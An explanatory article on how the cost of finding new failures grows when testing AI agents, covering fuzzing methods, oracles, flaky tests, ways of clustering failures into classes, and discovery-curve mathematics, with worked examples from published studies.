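# How the cost of finding new failures grows when testing AI agents

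## What a search for agent failures consists of and what it costs

An AI agent acts over many steps in an environment, for example by steering a car through traffic or carrying out an office task on a computer. Testers put the agent in one situation after another and look for those it handles badly. There are usually far more possible situations than anyone can test, and a well-trained agent copes with nearly all of them, so failures are rare and testers have to search for them. Researchers have studied such searches in ordinary software, in agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward) and in agents built on language models. In each case, the practical question is how much more testing it will take to find a failure that nobody has seen yet.

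### A parking agent under test

*Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) describes a simulated car park with 20 spaces. The agent controls a car's throttle and steering and has to park it in a target space, facing the right way. Its policy, the rule by which it chooses each action, is a neural network. A test case sets the target space, which other spaces are occupied, and the starting position and heading of the agent's car. An episode is one complete run from those conditions, and it ends when the car is in its space, hits a parked car or runs out of time. The oracle, which decides whether an episode counts as a failure, is a simple rule that fails the agent if it collides or does not park.

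Biagiola and Tonella allow only test cases in which a competent driver could succeed, so they rule out layouts where a parked car already occupies the target and limit how far away the agent's car can start. Their rules still allow more than ten million combinations of target and parked cars, before counting starting positions and headings, which vary continuously. A trained agent fails on few of these layouts. In *DREAMTEST*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) re-ran 4,547 layouts from a parking agent's training log, and the trained agent failed on 1.4% of them.

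The oracle is harder to design when a failure is less obvious than a collision. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes episodes that reach an unsafe state from episodes that only earn too little reward. A driverless car that ignores stop signs may arrive early and earn a high reward, so an oracle that checked only the reward would miss the failure.

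### The search loop

The tester chooses a test case, runs the episode, judges the outcome, compares any failure with those already recorded, and then chooses the next case. Each step can add to the cost of the search.

The simplest way to choose test cases is random testing, which draws each one independently from a fixed distribution. Fuzzing automatically generates or mutates inputs in very large numbers. Miller and colleagues proposed it in 1990 as a way to test software by flooding a program with generated input and watching for crashes, according to *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025). A fuzzer for agents generates or mutates starting conditions, and many fuzzers keep the promising ones and alter them slightly.

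Choosing which test cases to run often takes almost no time, but not always. In one of Xu and colleagues' driving tests, each test case is the shape of a road. One method drew 3,000 random roads, ranked them by predicted chance of failure and ran the top 50, which took 25 to 30 minutes in total. Another method, hill climbing, started with a road on which the agent had already failed and changed it step by step to raise the predicted chance of failure. It also ran 50 roads but took 30 to 40 hours, because it kept producing roads that broke the simulator's rules and had to try again.

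Running the episode usually takes the most time or money. A single simulator run can last tens of seconds, and a test on a real road requires a car and a human driver. For an agent built on a language model, most of the money goes to tokens, the units of text that the model reads and writes. Randomness can multiply the number of runs needed. Biagiola and Tonella used three simulators, two of which gave varying results from the same start. On those two, they ran each test case ten times and recorded a failure only if more than half the runs failed. Their comparison of ten search methods took 210,000 simulations in total.

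Judging whether an agent failed takes almost no effort when the oracle is a distance check in a simulator. It takes more when the tester has to make sure that the task was possible. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kang, You and colleagues (2026) count a crash as a failure only if a second, independently trained and more reliable agent succeeds from the same start, so each suspected crash requires another episode. When no rule can decide whether the agent failed, a person has to judge.

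Testers then compare each failure with the known ones. Xu and colleagues treat two test cases as the same if every number in them agrees to four decimal places. A computer can check this instantly, but the check catches only exact repeats. To decide whether two different crashes are the same failure, testers need a rule for grouping failing episodes into failure classes, and applying that rule may again take human time.

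### Episodes, hours and money

The cost of a whole search is roughly

*C* = *S* + *n*(*c* + *r* + *j*) + *f* × *h*

where *S* is any one-off preparation, *n* is the number of episodes, and *c*, *r* and *j* are the costs of choosing, running and judging one episode. The last term covers confirmation: *f* failures, each taking human effort worth *h*. Many studies report only *n*. That is reasonable when running the agent dwarfs every other cost, and misleading when it does not.

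In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) compared two ways of finding falls by a simulated humanoid. For the median agent in their experiment, random testing needed an expected 110,000 episodes to find one fall. They then trained a surrogate, a model that takes little compute to run and predicts which starting positions will end in a fall, and tested only the positions it rated most dangerous. This took 33 episodes, about 3,100 times fewer. The time saving was smaller. Random testing took 77 hours, while the guided search took about 6 minutes plus 70 minutes to train the surrogate, which made it 61 times faster overall.

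In other cases, which method does best depends on the unit. Kang and colleagues gave several methods 12 hours each to test a two-legged robot crossing rough ground. MDPFuzz is a fast fuzzer with light guidance. QDFuzz looks for crashes that differ in behaviour, and SeqDivFuzz tries to stop an episode early if it resembles previous ones. The last two columns are calculated from their counts.

| Method | Tests in 12 hours | Crashes found | Tests per crash | Seconds per crash |
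|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | 359,301 | 11,945 | 30 | 3.6 |
| Random testing | 444,764 | 8,026 | 55 | 5.4 |
| QDFuzz | 131,919 | 7,330 | 18 | 5.9 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 7,413 | 97 | 76 | 445 |

Per test, QDFuzz is clearly the best. Per hour it falls behind random testing, which picks its test cases blindly but gets through more than three times as many. Which ranking matters depends on the other terms in the formula. Suppose the oracle were slower and added a fifth of a second to every test: QDFuzz would then draw level with MDPFuzz, and with any slower oracle it would be the cheapest of the four. Or suppose a person spent one minute confirming each crash. The first three methods would then cost between 64 and 66 seconds per crash, and the choice between them would hardly matter. (Nobody would confirm them all, since 11,945 crashes at a minute each come to about 200 hours.)

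A search method's measured advantage also depends on whether its starting episodes count against the testing budget. The method of Zolfagharian and colleagues starts from 1,500 random episodes. On a task in which a cart balances a pole, it found 32% more failures than random testing when those episodes were left out of the budget, as they might be if the agent's supplier had already run them. The lead was 25% when the budget included the episodes and the failures among them counted as finds. On a second task, including them reduced the lead from 19.5% to 11%.

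### Four costs that are easy to confuse

"The cost of finding a failure" can mean at least four things. To distinguish these meanings, suppose a tester runs the parking agent on 1,000 random layouts and records ten failures, which fall into four classes.

| Episode | What happened | Failure class | New class? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Clips the neighbouring car while turning in | A | Yes |
| 110 | Clips the neighbouring car | A | No |
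| 130 | Runs out of time facing the wrong way | B | Yes |
| 240 | Clips the neighbouring car | A | No |
| 330 | Runs out of time facing the wrong way | B | No |
| 450 | Reverses into a car behind it | C | Yes |
| 560 | Clips the neighbouring car | A | No |
| 690 | Clips the neighbouring car | A | No |
| 820 | Runs out of time facing the wrong way | B | No |
| 950 | Circles the target and never enters | D | Yes |

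The cost of the first failure is 40 episodes, and the average cost per failure is 1,000 divided by 10, or 100 episodes. Under random testing, both have the same expected value, one divided by the failure rate, so the tester who found the first failure in only 40 episodes was lucky. The average will stay near 100 however long testing continues, because the agent does not change and every episode is equally likely to fail.

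The marginal cost is the amount of testing to expect before the next new failure class appears. The log records only past waits, which were 40, 90, 320 and 500 episodes, so the wait for a fifth class has to be estimated. An average of 100 episodes per failure would be a poor estimate. Dividing 1,000 episodes by four classes gives 250, which is probably also too low because it mixes the easy early finds with the slow late ones.

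Class A turned up five times, so random testing should hit this known failure again about once every 200 episodes. If the tester saved the layout and the simulator is deterministic, reproducing it takes only one episode. The number of episodes needed to reproduce a known failure matters for checking whether a repair worked, but it indicates very little about what else is wrong with the agent.

A method can be excellent on one of these measures and useless on another. Uesato and colleagues set out to minimise the cost of finding the first failure. They note that a tester who knew every test case's chance of failing would ideally run the one most likely to fail, repeatedly, until the agent failed. No strategy finds a first failure sooner on average. But a tester who kept running that case would never find a second failure class, unless the same starting position could lead to more than one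 kind of failure.

In the road-driving tests of Xu and colleagues, the average number of runs per failure was a poor guide to how well a genetic search found new failures. The search, which mutates and recombines roads on which the agent failed during training, produced an average of 36.8 failures in 50 runs, or one every 1.4 runs. But 33.0 of them were exact repeats of failures already in the training log. The other 3.8, or one per 13 runs, covered only about 1.1 groups of similar behaviour, or one group per 45 runs. The ranking method, using the same surrogate, found 12.2 failures that were not in the log, spread over 4.8 groups.

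The same split shows up in ordinary software. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) analysed fuzzing runs on almost three hundred open-source programs. With twice as many machines, a search found the same bugs in half the time, but finding each additional bug within the original time limit could require doubling the machines again.

### When the search finds nothing new

All this matters most when a tester has spent the budget without finding any new failures. There may be few left, or there may be many and the search has stalled or was never likely to reach them.

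The humanoid agents show how easily the second case can be mistaken for the first. Random testing would need over 300,000 episodes, more than the agent's entire training, for a 95% chance of seeing the median agent fall at least once. Uesato and colleagues also tried to rank 50 versions of the humanoid agent by reliability. After 500,000 episodes of random testing, 36 of the 50 had never failed, so the tester could only choose among those 36 at random. Testing with the surrogate selected a version more than three times as robust as one chosen that way.

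More effort can uncover new failures after a search seems finished. Böhme and Falk imagine a company whose fuzzers find nothing new in a month on 25,000 machines. The company then runs them on a hundred times as many machines for another month and finds five more critical bugs.

The search method itself can also cause a stall. In the 12-hour robot trials, one fuzzer, CureFuzz, ran out of test cases within eight hours. It had found 1,000 crashes in each of its five repetitions, the same as the number of test cases it started with. Kang and colleagues attribute the early stop to CureFuzz discarding starting cases as it runs. MDPFuzz, which keeps adding to its pool of test cases, found nearly twelve times as many crashes in the same agent.

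## How failures are defined and counted

MDPFuzz found nearly twelve times as many crashes as CureFuzz when every crash was counted. When Kang and colleagues grouped the crashes by similar behaviour, the lead shrank, with MDPFuzz covering about 13 groups and CureFuzz 2. Random testing found a third fewer crashes than MDPFuzz but covered more groups, nearly 16. Both comparisons use the same agent and test runs and differ only in what they count. The effort needed to find a new failure therefore depends on what the tester counts as failing, whether the agent could have succeeded, and which failures the tester treats as repeats.

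### What the oracle counts as a failure

Kang and colleagues tested agents in three simulated environments. In MountainCar, a car too weak to drive straight up a hill has to rock back and forth to gain speed, and it fails if it is still in the valley after 200 steps. In BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot fails if it falls within 300 steps. In CARLA, a detailed driving simulator, a car fails if it collides or does not reach its destination within 200 steps. They call all of these failures crashes, so a car that runs out of time because it waited too long at a junction counts the same as one that hits another car at speed.

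Such a count doesn't reflect severity. In the imaginary parking log of the previous section, only six of the ten failures were collisions, and these fell into two of the four classes. A tester who cared only about collisions would average 167 episodes per failure instead of 100, and 500 per class instead of 250. Reporting collisions and timeouts separately takes almost no extra work, since the oracle has to check for both anyway.

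An oracle can also compare two episodes. *Gimitest* (2026) presents a testing tool for reinforcement learning agents and tries it with a rule from earlier work, under which an agent has a bug if it solves a test case but fails an easier version of the same case. On the task of balancing a pole on a cart, the easier version starts with the pole closer to upright, and the tool found over 100 such bugs. One advantage of the rule is that the failed task was probably possible, since the agent solved a harder version. But the rule misses any weakness that makes the agent fail both versions, so its count isn't comparable with a count of every episode in which the pole falls.

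### Whether the agent could have succeeded

A failure on an impossible task is not evidence of a flaw in the agent. The parking tests excluded impossible layouts by rule. To check that the failed tasks were possible, Biagiola and Tonella resumed training on the failing cases that each search method had found, and the agents learned to complete them all. This is good evidence, but it requires another round of training.

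Kang and colleagues count a crash as a failure only if a second agent succeeds on the same task, so their check depends on how reliable the second agent is. In MountainCar and BipedalWalker, the second agents never failed on random test cases. In CARLA, the second agent failed on 2.5% of them and the agent under test on 7.2%, so the check could discard a solvable task because both agents failed on it. Under random testing, this could remove at most about a third of the failures. It probably removed fewer, since 6.6% of random tests still ended in a confirmed crash. But a safety team might particularly want to see the cases where two good agents both fail.

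The definition of a failure can greatly change how many tests it takes to find one. *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (2020) sorts the failures from 15,000 simulated driving tests by whether the car could have avoided them. About half could have been avoided by changing the car's planner, the software that decides how it moves. The rest were either unavoidable or avoidable only through a change unrelated to the planner. A tester who counted only the failures that a better-tuned planner could prevent would need roughly twice as many tests per failure as one who counted them all.

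### Failures that happen only some of the time

An agent can pass a test case on one run and fail it on the next. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists several causes in the simulator, including physics calculations, image rendering and processes that run at the same time. The tested system can also be the cause. For example, a lift controller that plans with a randomised search may send different lifts each time. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study in which one-third of CARLA driving scenarios were potentially flaky, meaning that their outcome could change between runs.

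Biagiola and Tonella counted a failure only when a majority of ten runs failed. Suppose a car leaves a certain road on 30% of its attempts. The majority rule would record a failure there only about 5% of the time, compared with 30% for a single run. The rule suits a tester who wants failures that developers can reproduce, but it is a poor measure of risk because it would usually miss this car, which is plainly unsafe.

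Researchers have also handled tests with varying outcomes in other ways. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes running the same test in several simulators and giving priority to outcomes on which they agree. For *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues fixed all the random events in advance, so that each test case had exactly one outcome. They acknowledge that this limits the search to failures that occur under those events. Xu and colleagues ran each proposed test once and accepted a noisy count, though they re-ran cases from the training log, where some recorded failures were out of date. If testers report how many runs of a test failed, such as three out of ten, readers can apply their own rule for what counts as a failure.

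### When two failures count as one

Kang and colleagues count crashes as "unique" if they differ in their starting conditions or their trajectory, the sequence of states the agent passes through. They argue that a car that hits the same obstacle from two slightly different positions may have misjudged the situation once and reacted too slowly the other time. That can happen, but the rule counts both crashes even if they have the same cause.

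In practice the rule removes very few crashes, because there are so many possible starting conditions that two random draws hardly ever coincide. Under random testing, unique crashes made up 0.9% of tests in MountainCar, 1.8% in BipedalWalker and 6.6% in CARLA. These figures are close to the agents' overall failure rates of 1.1%, 1.6% and 7.2%, estimated beforehand from 1,000 random cases each. "Unique" here means little more than "not an exact copy". Taken literally, the rule would even count one test case twice if the simulator varied between runs and the car crashed along two slightly different paths.

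To group crashes that merely resemble each other, researchers usually cluster them. Biagiola and Tonella set out most of the recipe that later studies follow:

1. Choose a quantity that describes what the agent did, and record it at every step of each failing episode. For the parking agent it is the car's position, and for a walking humanoid it is the height of the body.
2. Turn each recording into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. Episodes differ in length, so pad the shorter ones with zeros. If the longest drive has 100 steps and each step has two coordinates, every vector has 200 numbers.
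3. Reduce the number of dimensions. Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025), in *The Pursuit of Diversity*, do this with principal component analysis, which replaces each long vector with a few numbers that capture most of the differences between failures.
4. Cluster the vectors with the *k*-means algorithm. It places *k* centres, assigns each failure to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its failures, and repeats until the assignments settle.
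5. Choose *k*, the number of clusters, with the silhouette score. For each failure, let *a* be its average distance to the others in its cluster and *b* its average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. The score is (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of the two, averaged over all failures, and it approaches 1 when clusters are tight and far apart. Start at *k* = 2 and accept a higher number only if its score is at least 20% better than the best so far.
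6. Count the clusters that contain at least one failure. Bartlett and colleagues treat each cluster as a distinct type of failure.

Almost every step in counting distinct failures can change the total. On the same simulated driving task, Biagiola and Tonella recorded the car's position, while Xu and colleagues recorded its distance from the centre of the road. Two cars that run wide on different bends are far apart by position but may look alike by distance from the centre. Padding the recordings to equal length can also make two similar crashes seem different because one happened later.

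Under the 20% rule, the search starts at two clusters, so it can never return one, even if all the failures are alike. The silhouette score cannot exceed 1, so if two clusters score above 0.83, no larger number can be chosen, because none could score 20% higher. In Kang and colleagues' MountainCar results, all six methods have exactly 2.0 behaviour clusters. There may really be two kinds of failure, or the search may have stopped at its minimum. Xu and colleagues avoid choosing a single number of clusters, *k*, by reporting results for every *k* from 2 to 40.

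Mazouni and colleagues instead count the cells in a fixed grid that contain a failure. For an agent that lands a spacecraft, the axes are the craft's horizontal position and vertical speed when it first touches the ground, each split into 50 divisions. The count depends on the size of the cells and on what the axes measure. A search method called MAP-Elites filled 189% more failure cells than random testing, yet the final states of its failed landings were more alike than those from random testing. Mazouni and colleagues suggest that the craft touched down in many different places and then hit the same edge of the landscape. If so, a grid based on final position would count these landings as nearly one failure.

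### Different inputs, similar behaviour

Testers can cluster the starting conditions instead of the agent's trajectories. This measures input diversity rather than output diversity, and one can be high while the other is very low.

In Biagiola and Tonella's driving tests, a genetic search found 42 failures in 100 tests, nearly four times as many as the 11 found by a hill-climbing search, but its failures covered fewer kinds of behaviour. The 42 failures came from roads spread almost evenly over the input clusters, yet most of the resulting drives fell into one behaviour cluster. On average, the genetic search covered only 70% of the behaviour clusters, while the 11 failures from hill climbing covered all of them.

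Kang and colleagues found a similar split in BipedalWalker. SeqDivFuzz's crashes covered 8.0 input clusters but only 2.0 behaviour clusters, while QDFuzz's covered 2.0 input clusters and 16.4 behaviour clusters. (In one passage they describe the 8.0 as output diversity, but their table lists it under input.)

This split weakens Kang and colleagues' conclusion that the six methods uncover distinct crash behaviours. They infer this because the methods hardly ever found crashes from the same starting cases, but different starting cases do not establish that the crash behaviours differ. In another experiment, they trained a classifier to recognise an approaching BipedalWalker crash from the robot's observations and actions. When trained on one method's crashes, it was between 93% and 100% accurate on those of any other method. The classifier may simply have learned what a robot looks like just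 before it falls, but the crashes clearly had a lot in common.

### The same test runs at three different prices

The comparison by Kang and colleagues is large enough to show how much the counting rule can change the cost. They ran random testing and five fuzzers in all three environments, for 12 hours each, and repeated every run five times. Besides the fuzzers already described, they included G-Model, which uses a generative model to propose unusual test cases. The table below gives the costs for CARLA, calculated from their average counts, shown in brackets.

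| Method | Tests in 12 hours | Tests per unique crash | Tests per input cluster | Tests per behaviour cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | 1,909 | 6.6 (291) | 477 (4.0) | 955 (2.0) |
| QDFuzz | 2,175 | 11.2 (195) | 544 (4.0) | 518 (4.2) |
| G-Model | 2,380 | 12.7 (188) | 1,190 (2.0) | 229 (10.4) |
| Random testing | 2,377 | 15.1 (157) | 1,189 (2.0) | 383 (6.2) |
| CureFuzz | 2,217 | 15.8 (140) | 185 (12.0) | 300 (7.4) |
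| SeqDivFuzz | 2,067 | 26.8 (77) | 207 (10.0) | 246 (8.4) |

The ranking of the testing methods depends on how failures are counted. MDPFuzz ranks first per crash, needing less than half as much testing as the random method, and SeqDivFuzz ranks last. If failures are counted by behaviour cluster, MDPFuzz needs two and a half times as much testing as the random method and drops to last, while G-Model ranks first and SeqDivFuzz second. When the inputs are clustered instead, MDPFuzz again needs less testing than the random method, and G-Model falls to last.

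Some of these differences are much more reliable than others. MDPFuzz's 291 crashes are an average over five runs with a standard deviation of 55%, or about 160 crashes, so its lead over random testing could change considerably in another five runs. Its low number of behaviour clusters is more consistent. It found exactly two in every run, while random testing averaged 6.2 with a spread of only 7%. The order of the three methods that need the least testing per behaviour cluster is unreliable, because the cluster counts for SeqDivFuzz and CureFuzz vary by 58% and 71%.

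Bartlett and colleagues found a similar reversal on the parking task when they compared Biagiola and Tonella's genetic search with their own, which rewards variety as well as a high predicted chance of failure. Over 50 runs, Biagiola and Tonella's search found a median of 14.5 failures in 5 behaviour clusters, while the newer search found 10 failures in 7 clusters.

These figures are all averages, not marginal values. MDPFuzz might need far more than another 955 tests to find a third behaviour cluster, or might never find one. An average per cluster also favours methods that run few tests, because the easiest clusters are found first. In BipedalWalker, MDPFuzz's 11,945 crashes fall into about 13 behaviour clusters, or one cluster per 27,600 tests. SeqDivFuzz covered two clusters in only 7,413 tests, or one per 3,700, so its average is about a seventh of MDPFuzz's even though it found far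 fewer clusters.

To estimate a marginal cost, a tester needs to know when each class of failure first appeared, and ordinary clustering makes this hard to determine. Adding new failures can move the cluster boundaries and change the number of clusters, *k*, which may even fall as testing continues. A fixed grid avoids this problem. So does clustering all the failures just once, when testing ends, and then using the log to find when the search first reached each cluster.

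Some published measures of the effort needed to find a failure leave out most of the tests. Kang and colleagues report that MDPFuzz needed about one mutation per crash in MountainCar, but it ran 446,376 tests there to find 5,861 crashes, or about 76 tests per crash. The mutation count evidently excludes most of the tests that ended without a crash, although the tester has to run those too.

### Root causes as the unit

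When software crashes, developers fix the cause, and one cause can produce thousands of crashes. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018), a study of fuzzers for ordinary software, therefore counts two crashing inputs as the same bug if one minimal fix stops both crashes. The researchers applied this definition to cxxfilt, a program that decodes names in compiled C++ code. Developers had been fixing cxxfilt for years, so the researchers could run 57,142 crashing inputs on 812 versions of it and see which change stopped each crash.

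Nearly all the crashes came from nine bugs. A common automatic rule, which compares the parts of the code that each input executes, had counted 57,044 of them as unique. Another rule, which compares the last few function calls before the crash, counted 595, but about 16% of its call patterns matched more than one bug, so it would also have merged different bugs. Counting unique crashes instead of bugs also affected how fuzzers compared. The fuzzer AFLFast found significantly more unique crashes than AFL, but its lead in bugs was small and not statistically significant.

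*FirmReBugger* (Duong, Chesser and colleagues, 2026) describes both kinds of error in counting bugs in firmware, the software built into devices. One bug can leave different call patterns if a hardware signal interrupts the program at a different moment, and two separate bugs can corrupt the same memory and crash the program at the same point. Duong and colleagues therefore wrote an exact test for each of 313 known bugs and replayed the fuzzers' inputs to see which bugs they triggered. This works well for comparing fuzzers, but it cannot count bugs that nobody has described yet.

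Bugs are harder to count in agents controlled by neural networks, because developers cannot repair one line and see which failures disappear. They usually retrain the network, which changes its behaviour in many situations at once. When Biagiola and Tonella resumed training, their agents learned to handle every failing case. If that counted as one fix, all the failures would be one bug. But retraining is far from a minimal fix, and it can also cause new failures. After Kang and colleagues retrained the BipedalWalker agent on crashes, between 0.9% and 2.0% of a separate set of random tests showed failures that retraining had introduced.

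Researchers therefore often use clusters as a stand-in for causes. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) groups the inputs that a network misclassifies and treats each cluster as one fault, which it calls an approximation. *CAFD* (2026) uses the same method and cites earlier observations that failures in the same cluster share a cause. Both studies tested classifiers, and there is little direct evidence for agents. Kang and colleagues illustrate the link between clusters and causes with four BipedalWalker crashes. In two crashes from one cluster, the robot lost its footing at low speed and fell forward, and in two from another cluster it fell backward.

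Their retraining experiment is a tougher test of whether behaviour clusters matter to developers. They retrained the BipedalWalker agent on each method's crashes, then tested it again with all six methods. After retraining on QDFuzz's crashes, which covered the most behaviour clusters, QDFuzz found 42% fewer crashes, but MDPFuzz found 31% more and random testing 15% more. After retraining on SeqDivFuzz's crashes, which covered only two behaviour clusters, every method found between 2% and 80% fewer. However, that agent failed as often as before on the separate set of random cases. The experiment used only one agent and one way of retraining, but its results don't support the idea that a set of failures is more useful for repair when it covers more behaviour clusters.

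*ProbeAgent* (2026) proposes a way to test suspected causes of failure when a program can check the outcome of an agent's task. Each explanation of a failure identifies the wrong or missing action, the point in the task where it occurred, the condition that triggered it, and the action that would have corrected it. The tester then builds new tasks that keep the trigger but change the setting. If the failure recurs, that supports the explanation. For example, if an agent computed a result but did not deliver it, the tester gives it other tasks that require computing and delivering something.

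*ProbeAgent* includes the cost of building, checking and running these extra tasks in the budget. Someone also has to judge whether each failure fits a written description. A broad description such as "does not finish the job" groups together many failures that narrower ones, such as "forgets to attach the file", would count separately. How broad the descriptions are can change both the height and the shape of the discovery curve.

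Root causes are the better unit for counting failures when testers can check them by repairing the system or reproducing the failure in a new setting. Without such a check, a behaviour cluster is easier to defend, because other researchers can recompute it from the same trajectories. Calling the cluster a root cause adds a claim about why the failures happened, which grouping similar behaviour does not establish.

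### What to report with a count

For other researchers to compare a count with their own, a report should state:

- what the oracle treats as a failure, with separate counts for outcomes of different severity;
- how the testers ruled out impossible tasks, and how many suspected failures they discarded;
- how many times they ran each test case, and how many failing runs made it a failure;
- the rule for treating two failures as the same, including the recorded quantity, any padding, the clustering method and how they chose the number of clusters;
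- whether they clustered each method's failures separately or all together, since separate clusterings can draw different boundaries;
- the total number of tests, including those that found nothing, and the spread between repeated runs;
- the point in the budget at which each failure class first appeared.

It is even better to publish every failing episode with its trajectory and its place in the test sequence. Other researchers can then recount the failures under a different rule without rerunning the agent.

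## Why each new failure usually costs more than the last

If testers log when each failure class first appeared, they can plot a discovery curve of the number of classes found against the number of tests run. The curve usually climbs steeply and then flattens. As it flattens, finding the next new class takes more and more tests. For random testing, a short calculation shows why this number rises, and that it may rise slowly or very fast depending on how much rarer the rare failure classes are than the common ones.

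### The discovery curve under random testing

Suppose failure class *i* occurs with probability *p*ᵢ in each test, and that the agent, the distribution of test cases and the rule for grouping failures stay the same. One test misses the class with probability 1 − *p*ᵢ. Random tests are independent, so *n* tests all miss it with probability (1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ. The chance that 1,000 tests all miss a class is 0.7% if it occurs once in 200 tests on average, and 37% if it occurs once in 1,000.

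The chance of having found class *i* by then is 1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ. Adding these chances over all the classes gives the expected number found after *n* tests:

*S*(*n*) = Σ [1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ]

For the next test to discover class *i*, the first *n* tests must miss it and the next one must hit it, which has probability *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ. If each episode can belong to only one class, the chance that the next test finds any new class is the sum of these:

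*U*(*n*) = Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ

This is also the slope of the discovery curve, *S*(*n* + 1) − *S*(*n*). The marginal cost is roughly 1/*U*(*n*): if the next test has a 1 in 500 chance of finding something new, the tester should expect to run about 500 more. (The true average wait is somewhat longer, because *U*(*n*) averages over lucky and unlucky searches.)

Every term of *U*(*n*) shrinks as *n* grows, so under random testing the chance of finding a new class can only fall, whatever the probabilities are. A tester may still find two new classes in a row by luck.

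In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) borrowed this model from ecology, where biologists use the animals they catch to estimate how many species they have yet to see. Böhme distinguishes tests that belong to exactly one class from tests that can belong to several. A parking episode ends at the first collision, so it fits the one-class version. A language-model agent can make several mistakes in one episode, and *ProbeAgent* records each as a separate failure. The formula for *S*(*n*) still holds, but *U*(*n*) becomes the expected number of new classes in the next test, and the chance of finding at least one is lower than that number.

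Testers don't know the probabilities, so they have to estimate the curve from what they have seen so far, which a later section covers. Invented probabilities can show what shapes the curve can take.

### Equal, halving and power-law probabilities

Take an agent with 100 failure classes, each with a probability of 0.001 per test. One test in ten fails, and at the start every failure is new, so the first class costs 10 tests. Once the tester has found half the classes, the next one costs 20. The last costs 1,000, because only one test in 1,000 hits it. Finding all 100 takes

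1,000/100 + 1,000/99 + … + 1,000/1 ≈ 5,190 tests.

Mathematicians call this the coupon collector's problem, and Böhme and Falk compare it to collecting baseball cards. The first 50 classes take about 690 tests, while the last ten take about 2,930, more than half the total. All the classes here are equally hard to find, so each new one takes more tests only because fewer undiscovered classes are left.

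Some failures are usually much more common than others. Suppose the most common class of failure has a probability of 0.1 per test, the next 0.05, and so on, halving each time. A class with probability *p* takes 1/*p* tests to appear on average, so the first four classes take about 10, 20, 40 and 80 tests. The tenth takes about 5,000 and the twentieth about five million. Each new class takes about twice as many tests as the last, so the number of classes found grows with the logarithm of the number of tests, and doubling the number of tests adds about one more class.

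If the probabilities fall more slowly, as *p*ᵢ = 0.1 × *i*^(−1.5), the most common class again has a probability of 0.1, but the tenth has 0.003 and the hundredth 0.0001. Class *i* typically appears once *n* passes 1/*p*ᵢ, which is 10 × *i*^1.5, so *n* tests reach about as far as class (*n*/10)^(2/3). The full sum is larger by a factor of about 2.7, because many rarer classes also turn up by luck. This factor is constant, so the number of classes found still grows as about *n*^(2/3), and the marginal cost as *n*^(1/3). With eight times as many tests, the tester finds about four times as many classes, and finding the next new one takes about twice as many tests.

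The table shows the expected number of classes found in each example, with the approximate cost of the next one in brackets.

| Tests run | 100 equally likely classes | Halving probabilities | Power-law probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5 (11 tests) | 4.7 (70 tests) | 12 (12 tests) |
| 1,000 | 63 (27) | 8.0 (690) | 57 (26) |
| 10,000 | 100 (none left) | 11.3 (6,900) | 267 (56) |
| 100,000 | 100 (none left) | 14.6 (69,000) | 1,243 (121) |

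After 1,000 tests, the equal and power-law examples look almost the same, both in how many failure classes have been found and in how many more tests it takes to find the next one. But the agent in the equal example has only 37 failure classes left to find, while the agent in the power-law example has infinitely many.

As a rule of thumb, *n* tests find most of the classes with a probability well above 1/*n* and few of those well below it. The shape of the curve therefore depends on how many classes there are at each level of rarity. Gnedin, Hansen and Pitman (2007), in *Notes on the occupancy problem with infinitely many boxes*, study the case of infinitely many classes. They prove that the number found keeps growing for ever, but more slowly than the number of tests. Beyond that, they write, its growth "can be fairly arbitrary", so a tester cannot work out from mathematics alone how fast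 the cost will rise.

The power-law case is familiar from the study of language. Under Zipf's law, the frequency of the *i*-th most common word is proportional to *i*^(−α), with α near 1. Under Heaps' law, the number of different words in a text grows as a power of its length. *Zipf's Law Leads to Heaps' Law* (2010) connects the two laws. If α is above 1, the growth exponent is 1/α, so an α of 1.5 gives an exponent of 2/3. *A Simple Derivation of the Heap's Law from the Generalized Zipf's Law* (Boytsov, 2017) notes that such derivations tend to assume words are sampled independently, as random testing does for its samples.

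How fast the cost rises depends heavily on α. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) gives the classic result that the combined probability of the rare types falls as *n*^(1/α − 1), so the marginal cost rises as *n*^(1 − 1/α). It estimates α at about 1.5 for a programming-contest dataset and about 1 for two English text datasets. If failure classes were distributed like English words, each new one would cost hardly more than the last.

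### Finding known bugs again and finding new ones

Known failures stay just as easy to find again as a search goes on. In the halving example, a tester finds about 11 classes in 10,000 tests. A second simulator would halve the time this takes, but with both running for the full time, the tester would find only one more class.

Böhme and Falk found the same contrast in software. The idea that new bugs have an "exponential cost" comes from their study, which used more than four years of processor time. They ran the fuzzer LibFuzzer for six hours at a time on 263 programs from OSS-Fuzz, Google's testing service for open-source software, and on 25 benchmark programs with known vulnerabilities. They ran a second fuzzer, AFL, on six more programs for at least 96 hours. Both fuzzers keep inputs that reach new code and mutate them further.

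Böhme and Falk simulated the effect of more machines by taking the log of a single machine and dividing every time stamp by the number of machines. A bug that took one machine six hours to find counts as one that eight machines would find in 45 minutes. This assumes that the machines share every useful input instantly and without overhead, which Böhme and Falk acknowledge is optimistic.

Because of this rescaling, the study's law for known bugs, that twice the machines find them in half the time, is true by construction. For example, 166 of the LibFuzzer runs crashed within 5 hours and 55 minutes on one machine. The study's time for 512 machines, under a minute, is those 355 minutes divided by 512, or about 42 seconds. The law for new bugs, that each one requires exponentially more machines, does rest on observation, but of how discoveries slowed over time on one machine.

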